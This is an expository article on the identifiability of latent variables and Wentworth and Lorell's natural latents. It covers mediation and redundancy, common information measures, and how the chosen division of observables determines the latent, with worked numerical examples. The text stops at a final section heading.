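# Given factorizations of observables and the identifiability of latent variables

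## Background: hidden variables, observations and what it takes to recover one from the other

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model includes to explain data but that nobody observes directly, such as the general ability behind a set of test scores or the topic of a document. The observables are the variables that the model has to explain, and we can learn their joint distribution from the data. Two models with different latent variables can predict the observables equally well, in which case the data alone give no reason to prefer one set of latent variables to the other. A latent variable is identifiable when the data determine it, either completely or up to a harmless ambiguity such as the choice of units.

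In flexible models, the data usually leave far too much undetermined, so a latent variable is identifiable only with an added assumption or further information. One candidate for that information is a division of the observables into groups of measurements that belong together, decided before anyone looks for latents.

### A gas in two regions

Suppose a sealed vessel of gas at equilibrium is divided by an imaginary line down the middle. Let X1 be the positions and velocities of all the molecules on the left, and X2 those of the molecules on the right. A modeller with no concept of temperature would notice, over many vessels, that when the molecules on the left are fast, those on the right tend to be fast too. She could account for this by adding a number Λ that both regions share. Her model would draw Λ from a distribution P[Λ], then draw X1 from P[X1 | Λ] and X2 from P[X2 | Λ]. Statisticians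 call this a generative model. It goes from the latent variable Λ to the observables X1 and X2, but the modeller sees only the molecules, so she has to infer Λ from them.

The modeller does not have to choose temperature as her latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent as any rule P[Λ | X] for drawing a value of Λ given the observables X. The average speed on the left side of the gas qualifies, and so does the roll of a die in another room. Different modellers of the same gas share the distribution of X, and each adds her own latents to it.

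### Conditional independence and entropy

We can rule out most of the die rolls and other useless latents by requiring a latent to serve a purpose, which we define using two notions from probability theory. A toy version of the vessel illustrates both. The gas is hot or cold with probability 0.5 each, and each region has one detector. A detector reads "fast" with probability 0.8 if the gas is hot and 0.2 if it is cold, and at a given temperature the two detectors don't influence each other.

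Each detector reads "fast" half the time. If the two were independent, both would read "fast" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true figure is higher: 0.5 × 0.64 from the hot vessels plus 0.5 × 0.04 from the cold ones, or 0.34. Look only at hot vessels, though, and the figure is 0.64, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8. The detectors are dependent overall and independent once the temperature is known. This is conditional independence, and in symbols it reads

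P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ] for every value of Λ.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable that takes its i-th value with probability p_i, it is H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i, in bits. The temperature of the toy gas has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. Conditional entropy, written H(Λ | X), is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, once X is known. A "fast" reading on the left detector raises the probability of "hot" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a variable split 0.8 to 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A "slow" reading leaves the same amount, so H(Λ | X1) = 0.72. Reading both detectors lowers the conditional entropy to 0.54.

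The conditional entropy of Λ given X is zero exactly when X determines Λ. A real region of gas holds so many molecules that either half alone leaves almost no uncertainty about the temperature. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes one variable as approximately "determined by" another when the conditional entropy of the first given the second is near zero.

### What identifiability requires

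*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the textbook definition of identifiability. A model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each setting of its parameters θ. The model is identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution over the observables. Identifiability depends on the model and not on the estimation method. The definition assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

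Their example is a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal that probability. But a computer could also simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number z from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" whenever z is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two. Fixing σ at 1 by convention makes μ identifiable without changing the coin.

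Factor analysis, which psychologists have long used to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, shaped the field. It models the scores as x = As + n, where s contains the Gaussian factors, A is the unknown matrix that mixes them, and n is noise. If one analyst reports two independent factors of equal variance, "verbal" and "spatial", a second analyst can instead report their sum and difference, suitably rescaled. These are also independent Gaussians of equal variance, and with a compensating change in A they predict every score equally well. The same is true of any other rotation of the two factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats this as the minimal case of a problem in deep learning, since the factor model is also a generative neural network with a single hidden layer.

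Even when the parameters are identified, the latent in a particular case may remain uncertain. Without noise, a modeller who knows A can recover the factors by inverting the mixture, at least when there are as many scores as factors. With noise, knowing A is not enough, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out. Likewise, in the toy gas example, a modeller who knows the figures 0.8 and 0.2 exactly still has, on average, 0.54 bits of uncertainty about whether a given vessel is hot.

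### Unique up to what, and among which models

Observations of molecules alone cannot determine temperature in degrees Celsius, because Fahrenheit would fit them just as well. Every uniqueness result for latent variables therefore holds only up to a list of changes to those variables, such as a change of units. The list depends on which models are considered.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) formalize this in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*. A change of latents can go undetected only if it turns one permitted mixing function (the function from latents to observations) into another, and one permitted latent distribution into another. The remaining indeterminacy consists of the changes that meet both conditions, so permitting fewer functions or fewer distributions can reduce it. They use this to explain an old puzzle about independent component analysis (ICA), which has the same form as factor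 analysis but assumes non-Gaussian sources, which rules out the rotations. ICA nevertheless leaves the scale of each source open, while factor analysis does not. Factor analysis fixes the distribution of its factors in advance, so rescaling a factor would produce a distribution that isn't permitted. ICA permits a whole family of distributions, which still includes the distribution of a rescaled source.

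Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if only the trivial change to the latent variables leaves the distribution of observations the same. They show that this is attainable even with very flexible mixing functions, for instance by fixing the latent distributions before training and supplying data from several distinct environments. Weaker results are often good enough, because whether the remaining changes matter depends on how the latent variables will be used. For example, whether the left half of the vessel is hotter than the right has the same answer in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but whether it is twice as hot depends on the scale.

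Two grades of identifiability are common. Suppose a method returns two numbers for the gas's two unknowns, temperature and pressure. Under the weaker grade, block identifiability, the two numbers together carry the same information as the true pair, but each may mix temperature with pressure. In suitable units, the method might return their sum and their difference. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines block identifiability for pairs of images that share their content and may differ in style. The recovered block ĉ must equal h(c), where c is the true content and h is some invertible function, so ĉ keeps all the information in c and adds none from the style. For the gas, the style would be the exact position of each molecule.

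The stronger grade is component-wise identifiability, in which one of the two numbers depends on temperature alone and the other on pressure alone, although the method need not determine which is which or in what units. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write this as Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)), where each learned latent Z_j is an invertible function ψ_j of a single true latent, after some reordering π. They call the block version weaker but often more realistic. As *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) explains, component-wise identifiability implies block identifiability, and the two are equivalent when every block has one member.

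Neither grade makes a latent variable meaningful. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of principal components, the directions in which data vary most, which are well defined but often meaningless.

### Two research programmes

John Wentworth and David Lorell came to latents from the problem of translation. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, two agents called Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. Their predictions agree, but their latents may have nothing in common, a worry that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They counter that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and cite some evidence that separately trained neural networks converge on similar representations. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is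 a function of Bob's, for any latent of Bob's that explains all the dependence between the parts of what they both observe. Hers must be a natural latent, meaning that the parts are independent given it and each part alone determines it. Their standard example is temperature in the two regions of gas. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the practical motive, which is to connect the internals of a neural network's model to those of a human's. The definition also has a looser, "stochastic" version. Whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent always implies the existence of a strict one was an open problem until August 2026, when a new proof replaced the flawed one published a year earlier in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

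Causal representation learning is a larger field that comes out of statistics and machine learning. Its older core is independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate ICA with an algorithm that separates four mixed signals into their original sources without information about how they were mixed. This works if the mixing is linear and the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. It fails if the mixing can be any invertible nonlinear function and the samples have no order or labels, so nonlinear ICA has since relied on side information such as a time index or a second view of the same scene. Causal representation learning keeps the unknown nonlinear mixing but allows the latents to influence one another, and it aims to recover both the latents and the graph of influences. In Moran and Aragam's example, the observables are the activity levels of thousands of genes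 in a cell, and the latents are the biological processes that drive them. New theorems still appear steadily. For example, *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) gives conditions for component-wise recovery from data whose distribution shifts over time.

The second programme usually assumes that there are true latents to be found. Xi and Bloem-Reddy remark that this takes a philosophical position on the reality of latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell don't make this assumption, since they only compare one agent's latents with another's. The programmes are closer than this suggests, because the definition of identifiability also compares two models that produce the same data, which we can call Alice's and Bob's. The two theories differ in how they restrict the models Bob may use. Wentworth and Lorell's restriction refers to the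 parts of the observables, so someone must first specify those parts. They assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on "*some* way to break up X".

### Two meanings of "factorization"

The literature often calls this breaking-up a factorization, but the word has two related meanings. In the first, to factorize the observables is to sort them into groups, as with left and right in the vessel. "Division" is a less ambiguous name for this, with "chunk" for each group. In the second, a probability distribution factorizes when we can write it as a product of terms, as in the gas model: P[X1, X2, Λ] = P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ].

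A product need not express any assumption. Moran and Aragam note that the rules of probability alone allow the distribution of any two variables to be written as both p(z1) · p(z2 | z1) and p(z2) · p(z1 | z2). The product for the gas does express an assumption, because its term for X2 does not include X1. Writing that product requires first deciding which molecules go into X1 and which into X2. So a factorization in the second sense, when it expresses conditional independence between chunks, presupposes a factorization in the first sense.

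Chunks are groups of observables, so they also differ from the blocks in block identifiability, which are groups of latents.

### Three ways to be given a division

A hundred detectors in the vessel, fifty on each side, might each be connected to a computer by a cable. If every cable is tagged "left" or "right", the modeller knows the division. If the cables are untagged but she is sure there are two sides, she may assume that a division exists without knowing which cable belongs to which side. Or she may try to derive the division by working out from the readings which cables go together.

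Theorems about latents differ in the same way, and those with known labels start from the most information. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) has one such theorem. The data come from several modalities, such as pictures and sound, and the learner knows which is which. Under further conditions, the latents common to each subset of modalities are block-identified. According to Moran and Aragam, factor analysis has used all three versions of a related assumption. An early approach removed the rotational ambiguity by tying the factors to the first few observed features, in a fixed order. A later one tied them to an unknown set of features instead. A third relies on "anchor" features, each of which depends on a single factor, and under additional assumptions the analyst can find them from the covariances in the data. Deriving a structure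 from data usually still requires assumptions, and even the third approach assumes that anchors exist.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem belongs to the case where the labels are known, since Alice and Bob use the same X1 and X2 from the start. They hint at something more ambitious with the phrase "or converge". Wentworth does too in slides that describe everyday abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that matters far away from it. He adds that "we can pick the chunks" to keep the summaries small, but he gives no rule there for picking them.

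Two modellers who agree on where to divide the vessel into left and right halves can translate between their notions of temperature. But a modeller who has one undivided list of readings, and no limit on how the latents produced it, cannot in general recover any latent. Is the agreed division simply the side information that identifiability theorems have always needed? If so, how much of the answer does it already determine, could anyone compute it from the readings instead of agreeing on it, and would a human and an AI divide the vessel in the same place?

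## How natural latents become unique, and where the division enters the proof

Whether an agreed division works as side information depends on how the uniqueness proof uses it. In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the observables X but may explain them with different latents, Λ^A and Λ^B. They may also disagree about anything outside X. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ^A is a function of Λ^B, whichever latent Bob uses.

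Both agents divide the observables into the same chunks, including at least X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture chunks separated in time or space, but the mathematics doesn't require this. They assume only that the agents share "*some*" division, and don't restrict which one.

### Mediation and redundancy in bits

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if the two chunks are conditionally independent given Λ. In the toy vessel from the background section, the temperature mediates between the two detectors, and the unknown bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators, arguing that anyone who builds a generative model normally wants its latents to explain how the observables interact.

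Few latents mediate perfectly, so we need a measure of the shortfall. The mutual information of two variables, I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1 | X2), is the number of bits by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the toy vessel, a detector's reading has an entropy of 1 bit. The other detector's reading lowers that to 0.904, so the two share 0.096 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X1; X2 | Λ), is the same quantity for someone who already knows Λ, and it is zero exactly when Λ mediates. It serves as the mediation error, ε_med. (The official definition is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, but with two chunks the numbers coincide.)

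A latent Λ′ is a redund if each chunk alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) and Λ′ = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle photograph cut into small patches, where any one patch of the frame reveals the bicycle's colour. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies ε1 = H(Λ′ | X1) and ε2 = H(Λ′ | X2).

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. In the toy vessel, temperature mediates exactly, but a single detector leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so temperature is a very poor redund. If each side instead has fifty detectors, each as unreliable as before and erring independently, either side alone leaves only about five millionths of a bit of uncertainty, so temperature becomes a good redund.

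### A mediator determines every redund

By the central theorem, any mediator determines any redund over the same chunks. The proof of the exact case takes only a few lines. Let Bob's latent Λ be a mediator and Alice's latent Λ′ a redund, and fix a value λ of Λ.

Given λ, X1 and X2 are independent. Since f1(X1) depends only on X1 and f2(X2) only on X2, these two results are also independent given λ. But they always agree, because both equal Λ′, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If the left half of the gas could come out as "hot" or "cold" given λ, then by independence the left half would sometimes be hot while the right half was cold. So Λ′ takes a single value for each λ, which makes it a function of Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe that is the only route between the chunks, so anything present at both ends must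 have passed through it.

For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but a proof in terms of information is shorter. The table lists the steps of the shorter proof and marks where each one relies on the division.

| Step | Reason | Use of the division |
|---|---|---|
| H(Λ′ ∣ Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 ∣ Λ) + H(Λ′ ∣ Λ, X1) | Definition of mutual information | None. Any variable could replace X1 |
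| H(Λ′ ∣ Λ, X1) ≤ H(Λ′ ∣ X1) = ε1 | Further knowledge never raises entropy on average | Yes: redundancy in X1 |
| I(Λ′; X1 ∣ Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 ∣ Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 ∣ Λ, X2) | Chain rule for mutual information | None. Any variable could replace X2 |
| I(X1; X2 ∣ Λ) = ε_med | Definition of the mediation error | Yes: mediation between X1 and X2 |
| I(Λ′; X1 ∣ Λ, X2) ≤ H(Λ′ ∣ X2) = ε2 | Nothing can reveal more about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains | Yes: redundancy in X2 |

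Adding up the pieces gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2.

If all three errors are zero, Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about Alice's. The algebra holds for any variables. The division into X1 and X2 enters through the three lines that introduce the premises, each of which requires both to be particular, known variables.

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly a redund, because both batches usually have the same one. They can easily differ only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%, and there the uncertainty about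 the median is close to a full bit. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Counting that error once for each batch gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on Carol's remaining uncertainty about the median when she knows the bias.

Carol computes the median from the first batch, so that batch determines it exactly and ε1 is zero. Only the second batch contributes to the bound, which tightens to 0.058 bits.

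Carol's median is a redund but not a natural latent, though, because it fails to mediate between the batches. Two batches of this size share roughly 3.9 bits of information, since either one gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. A variable with only two values can account for at most one of those bits, which leaves nearly three unexplained. The theorem still covers Carol's median, because the translation requires only Bob's latent to mediate.

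### From the theorem to uniqueness

Suppose that Alice's latent satisfies both conditions. It is a redund, so every mediator determines it. Since it is also a mediator, it is the smallest one, and any other mediator contains all of its information and possibly more. For example, Bob might explain the gas with the temperature and the colour of the vessel. His latent is still a mediator, and Alice can recover the temperature from it by ignoring the colour.

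Alice's latent is also the largest redund because, as a mediator, it determines every other redund. For example, whether the gas is above 50 °C is a redund, since either half of the gas reveals it, and the temperature determines it.

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over X1 and X2, the theorem applies in both directions. Each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic, meaning that an invertible function maps one to the other. If the latents are only approximately natural, each leaves a bounded number of bits of uncertainty about the other. Isomorphism is a weak standard of sameness, since temperature is isomorphic even to an arbitrary code that gives each temperature its own serial number.

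Each of these results requires the two latents to satisfy their conditions over the same chunks. If Alice's latent is natural over left and right and Bob's is natural over top and bottom, the proof does not establish a translation between the two latents, although one may exist for other reasons.

### The converse, with the chunks as Bob's latents

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. If her latent mediates, and is a function of Bob's latent for every mediator Bob might choose, then it must be natural.

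The proof uses two choices of Bob's latent. He may set Λ^B = X1, which is a valid mediator because X1 is constant once we know it, and a constant is independent of everything. So Alice's latent has to be a function of X1. Bob may also set Λ^B = X2, and then her latent has to be a function of X2. A latent that is a function of X1 and also of X2 is a redund, which is the condition that was missing.

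We can't drop the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, Alice could always get her guarantee by choosing a constant, which carries no information but is a function of any latent Bob could use.

The converse relies on the division more heavily than the theorem does, because here the chunks themselves serve as latents. If Bob uses X1 as his latent, then in his model nature first draws the complete state of the left half of the gas, and the right half follows from it. Most people would find this explanation strange, but it satisfies every requirement, and Wentworth and Lorell state their result without further constraints on Bob. If we had grounds to exclude such models, Alice might be able to guarantee translation for latents that aren't natural. Most identifiability theorems restrict the models in this way from the start.

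### One chunk

Suppose the agents don't divide X at all. The mediation condition equates P[X | Λ] with a product of one factor per chunk, so with a single chunk it becomes P[X | Λ] = P[X | Λ], which is true of any latent, even one independent of X. The redundancy condition requires only that Λ be a function of X. Every function of X is therefore a natural latent, including a constant, the full list of positions and velocities, and whether the number of fast molecules is even. A constant doesn't determine the full list, so natural latents are no longer unique.

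With only one chunk, the exact proof fails at the step that compares f1(X1) with f2(X2), two results that Alice computed from separate sources and that nevertheless agreed. She now has one result and nothing to compare it with. In the version in bits, the mediation error compares X1 with X2, and an undivided X provides only one of them.

Even if the agents have many chunks, the proof needs only two, provided that Bob's latent mediates between them and each determines Alice's latent. The two must be distinct, because using the same list for both, with X1 = X2 = X, restores uniqueness in a useless way. The list is independent of itself given Λ only if Λ determines it completely, so the only natural latent is the entire list.

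On undivided data, the theorem's guarantee of at most one natural latent, up to isomorphism, fails entirely, because every function of X is then a natural latent.

### Four presuppositions

The uniqueness result assumes that the agents share a division, that both agents' latents mediate over it, that the agents agree on the distribution, and that some mediator is also a redund. These assumptions are distinct and can fail separately, though they are easy to confuse because all four mention X1 and X2.

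The agents choose the division, or circumstances determine it for them, before either has a latent. The division is neither true nor false, and none of the other assumptions can be stated without it.

Mediation constrains the latents rather than the chunks. Any two chunks are independent given the first, X1, as the converse shows, so a mediator exists however the agents divide X. The assumption excludes cases where Bob leaves some of the dependence between the chunks outside his latent. For example, he might model the gas with no latent and a direct influence of the left half on the right. His predictions could be perfect, and Alice would still find nothing in his latent to translate. If we add X1 to his latent, the combination mediates and the theorem applies again.

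Mediation also has to hold only within each agent's own model. Alice's latent must make X1 and X2 conditionally independent under Alice's model, and Bob's must do the same under Bob's. Neither model has to describe the physical process correctly.

The proof also relies on Alice and Bob agreeing on the distribution. Under Alice's distribution, f1(X1) and f2(X2) are equal with probability 1, and the proof uses this fact in Bob's model, where his latent is defined. If Bob thought that the left half could be hot while the right half was cold, her redund wouldn't be a redund for him. Exact agreement ensures that the equality holds in both models. How much the result weakens when they agree only approximately is a separate question.

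Whether a redundant mediator exists depends only on the joint distribution of the chunks, so the agents cannot create one by cooperating. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the chunks are independent given that common value. They add that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate in practice.

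### Common information and the existence of natural latents

Information theorists studied both halves of this condition in the 1970s. Karakasis and Saad (2026) recount the history in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner defined the information two variables share as only what can be determined with certainty from either one alone. Two years later Aaron Wyner asked how much information a latent must carry to make two variables conditionally independent. In the vocabulary of natural latents, Gács and Körner measured the largest redund and Wyner the smallest mediator. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* explains this correspondence.

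The largest redund can be found by drawing a graph. The possible values of X1 go in one column and those of X2 in another, and a line joins two values whenever they can occur together. A redund has to take the same value at both ends of each line, so it is constant over every connected piece of the graph. The largest redund is therefore the label of the connected piece. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) defines the "common part" of two variables as this label. The label's entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

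Suppose each of the two detectors in the vessel shows one of four symbols. In a cold vessel each detector shows 1 or 2 at random, independently of the other, and in a hot vessel each shows 3 or 4 in the same way. The drawing has two pieces, one with the symbols 1 and 2 in both columns and the other with 3 and 4. The label of the piece is the temperature, and it carries 1 bit. The detectors are independent given the temperature, so temperature is an exact natural latent. With the earlier detectors, which err one time in five, every pair of readings can occur, so the drawing is in one piece. The only redunds are therefore constants, and the Gács–Körner common information is zero.

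Gács–Körner common information depends only on which pairs of values are possible, not on how likely they are. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives the example of a fair bit and a copy of it that is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but their common information drops to zero, from 1 bit for an exact copy.

Wyner's common information is the smallest value of I(X1, X2; Λ) that any exact mediator Λ can have. Wyner solved the case of two fair bits that sometimes disagree. The best mediator is a hidden fair bit that each of them copies with error rate a, where 2a(1 − a) is the rate at which they disagree. The toy detectors disagree 32% of the time, which gives a = 0.2, the detectors' actual error rate. So in the toy vessel, no exact mediator carries less information about the two readings than temperature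 does. Temperature carries 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits about them, almost five times the mutual information between the readings.

The three quantities always come in the same order, with Gács–Körner common information at most equal to mutual information, and mutual information at most equal to Wyner's. Half of this follows from a short derivation in *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016). If K is the common part, then K is a function of X1 and also of X2, and the chain rule gives

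I(X1; X2) = H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K).

The last term is the mediation error of the common part K, so K accounts for all of the mutual information exactly when it mediates. Yu and Tan (2022) show in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* that both inequalities become equalities under the same condition. An exact natural latent therefore exists exactly when all three numbers are equal.

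| Chunks | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-symbol detectors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two detectors with 20% errors | 0 | 0.096 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Two Gaussian measurements with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 bits | 1.58 bits |

Only the four-symbol detectors have a nontrivial exact natural latent. Such cases are rare because a little noise is enough to connect the pieces of the drawing.

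The Gács–Körner label exists for every pair of chunks and is unique up to relabelling, whether or not it mediates. The division alone therefore gives a unique latent, although that latent is often a constant. Requiring this latent to mediate as well ensures that it explains everything the chunks share, but a latent that meets both requirements may not exist. Karakasis and Saad point out that several recent theorems on the identifiability of common factors also use Wyner's conditional independence as a key condition.

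### How close an approximate natural latent can come

Redundancy also has a weaker, "stochastic" definition. Instead of requiring one chunk to determine the latent, it requires only that each chunk add no information about the latent once we know the other. The errors are then I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2). For temperature in the toy vessel, each is 0.18 bits instead of 0.72, because the weaker definition doesn't count the uncertainty about the temperature that remains after reading both detectors.

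*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives an identity for these errors that holds for any latent and any two chunks:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term is the mediation error. For the toy vessel, the left side is about 0.36 bits. On the right, the latent carries 0.46 bits, the detectors share 0.096 bits, and the mediation error is zero, so the right side is also about 0.36 bits. If a latent mediates exactly, its total redundancy error can't be smaller than the gap between Wyner's common information and the mutual information.

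For two correlated Gaussian measurements, the gap rises towards a full bit as the correlation approaches 1, so any exact mediator has an average redundancy error of nearly half a bit per chunk. But at a correlation of exactly 1, the error drops to zero. Allowing a little mediation error lowers the redundancy error, but when the correlation is very high, the larger of the two errors still can't go below about a fifth of a bit.

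A die of unknown bias behaves similarly. However many rolls Alice has seen, a second run of equal length doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her about half a bit more information about the bias. More data therefore never makes the exact bias an exact redund. The error nearly disappeared with the fifty detectors because the toy temperature has only two values and enough readings will settle which is correct, whereas a continuous quantity always has more digits to learn. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* accordingly treats the bias as natural only "to reasonable precision". Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from one run, but the rounded value doesn't account for the effect of the discarded digits, which adds mediation error.

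How much this loss matters depends on how much information the chunks share. A fifth of a bit is small when two long runs of rolls share many bits, but it is more than the two toy detectors share in total. The uniqueness theorem holds in both cases, but Alice learns almost nothing from its bound in the second.

The uniqueness proof above uses the deterministic definition. A latent that satisfies only the stochastic definition may not be unique, because we can attach irrelevant noise to it. For example, we can append a die roll to the exact temperature of the four-symbol vessel. Neither detector determines the roll, but once we have read one, the other adds no information about it, so the combination is a stochastic natural latent. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains, the label of the connected piece is always a deterministic natural latent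 in the exact case, and we can discard the noise.

It proved much harder to settle whether something similar works in the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to understand the proof and improve its bound, and found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the step and withdrew the proof.

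A year later, Lorell proved the result by another route in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2026), with help from language models and in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. For any stochastic latent over two chunks with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most C times the sum of the stochastic latent's three errors, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the distribution. C was 1,771 in the first version, and contributors later lowered it to 96. Another contributor showed that it can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be close to 2.

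With C at 96, the theorem gives useful bounds only for latents whose errors are already very small. The toy temperature has a total stochastic error of 0.36 bits, so the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 35 bits, which is too loose to be useful. A constant is a far better approximate natural latent for that vessel, because it is perfectly redundant and its mediation error is just the 0.096 bits that the detectors share. So when two chunks have little in common, the latent that best satisfies the conditions may have no content.

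## How much the choice of division decides which latent is found

The uniqueness theorem holds for one division at a time. We can measure how much the division matters by keeping the distribution of the observables fixed, changing the division, and counting the different natural latents that result. The count can be one or in the millions, depending on which divisions we allow.

### Seven divisions of four bits

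Suppose four registers hold one bit each, called a, a′, b and b′. The bits a and b are independent fair coin tosses, a′ always equals a, and b′ always equals b. There are seven ways to sort the registers into two chunks, and each has an exact natural latent.

| First chunk | Second chunk | Natural latent | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a′, b′ | (a, b) | 2 bits |
| a, b′ | a′, b | (a, b) | 2 bits |
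| a | a′, b, b′ | a | 1 bit |
| a′ | a, b, b′ | a | 1 bit |
| b | a, a′, b′ | b | 1 bit |
| b′ | a, a′, b | b | 1 bit |
| a, a′ | b, b′ | a constant | 0 bits |

The latent contains a bit exactly when the division puts that bit's two copies in different chunks. In the third row, for example, both chunks reveal a. Once we know a, the first chunk is fixed, so the chunks are independent. In the last row, neither bit has a copy in both chunks, so the chunks share no information.

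If Alice uses the division in the third row and Bob uses the one in the fifth, each has an exact natural latent that is unique for that division. But a and b are independent, so Alice's latent carries no information about Bob's, and they cannot translate between the two even though they agree on the distribution of all four registers.

Picking one of seven divisions takes log2 7, or about 2.8 bits. Several divisions lead to the same latent, so there are only four possible latents, and the choice of division can contribute at most 2 bits to which one we get. The number of possible latents grows with the number of registers. With n duplicated bits, a division can separate the copies of any subset of them, so there are 2^n possible latents. Twenty duplicated bits in forty registers give more than a million.

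The number of chunks also matters. If we sort the four registers into three or four chunks, no exact natural latent exists. For example, if the chunks are a, a′ and the pair (b, b′), a redund would have to be a function of a and also of the pair. It can therefore only be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why a and a′ always agree.

The choice of division also decides which latent is found in gases. Suppose two rigid, sealed vessels contain independently chosen amounts of gas, so their pressures differ, but they touch and reach the same temperature. If each vessel is a chunk, the natural latent is the temperature. If one chunk is the left halves of both vessels and the other is the right halves, the latent is the temperature together with both pressures. Both divisions are reasonable, and a physicist might want either latent.

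### Sixteen outcomes and any function at all

These examples kept the registers fixed and changed only their grouping. But the theorem applies to any two random variables X1 and X2, so far more divisions are possible.

Take a fair die with sixteen sides. Let f be any function of the outcome that has four values and takes each of them on four outcomes, so that f sorts the outcomes into four blocks of four. Now lay out each block as a 2 by 2 grid, in any order. Every outcome then has a block, a row and a column, and we can define

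X1 = (f, row) and X2 = (f, column).

For instance, one block might have outcomes 2 and 7 in its upper row and 11 and 16 in its lower row. If the die shows 7, X1 is "first block, upper row" and X2 is "first block, right column". Together they identify the outcome, so the pair loses no information.

The function f is a redund because it can be computed from either X1 or X2 alone. It is also a mediator because the four cells within a block are equally likely, so once the block is known, knowing the row doesn't help predict the column. So f is an exact natural latent with 2 bits of information, and it is the only one for this X1 and X2, up to relabelling.

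The argument uses nothing about f except the size of its blocks. The number of ways to sort sixteen outcomes into four blocks of four is

16! / ((4!)^4 · 4!) = 2,627,625,

and every one of them is the natural latent of some division. Selecting one takes about 21 bits, against under 3 bits for selecting one of the seven divisions above. (Both examples are elementary constructions for illustration, not results from the literature.)

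X1 and X2 both contain f, so they are not a product decomposition of the sixteen outcomes. In a product decomposition, every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other. X1 and X2 have eight values each, which would make 64 combinations, but only sixteen occur. If we instead use a product decomposition, say two variables with four values each, then all sixteen pairs are equally likely and the variables are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant. For this die, the latent therefore comes entirely from the overlap, which the analyst created by including f in both X1 and X2.

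### A thousand rolls of a die

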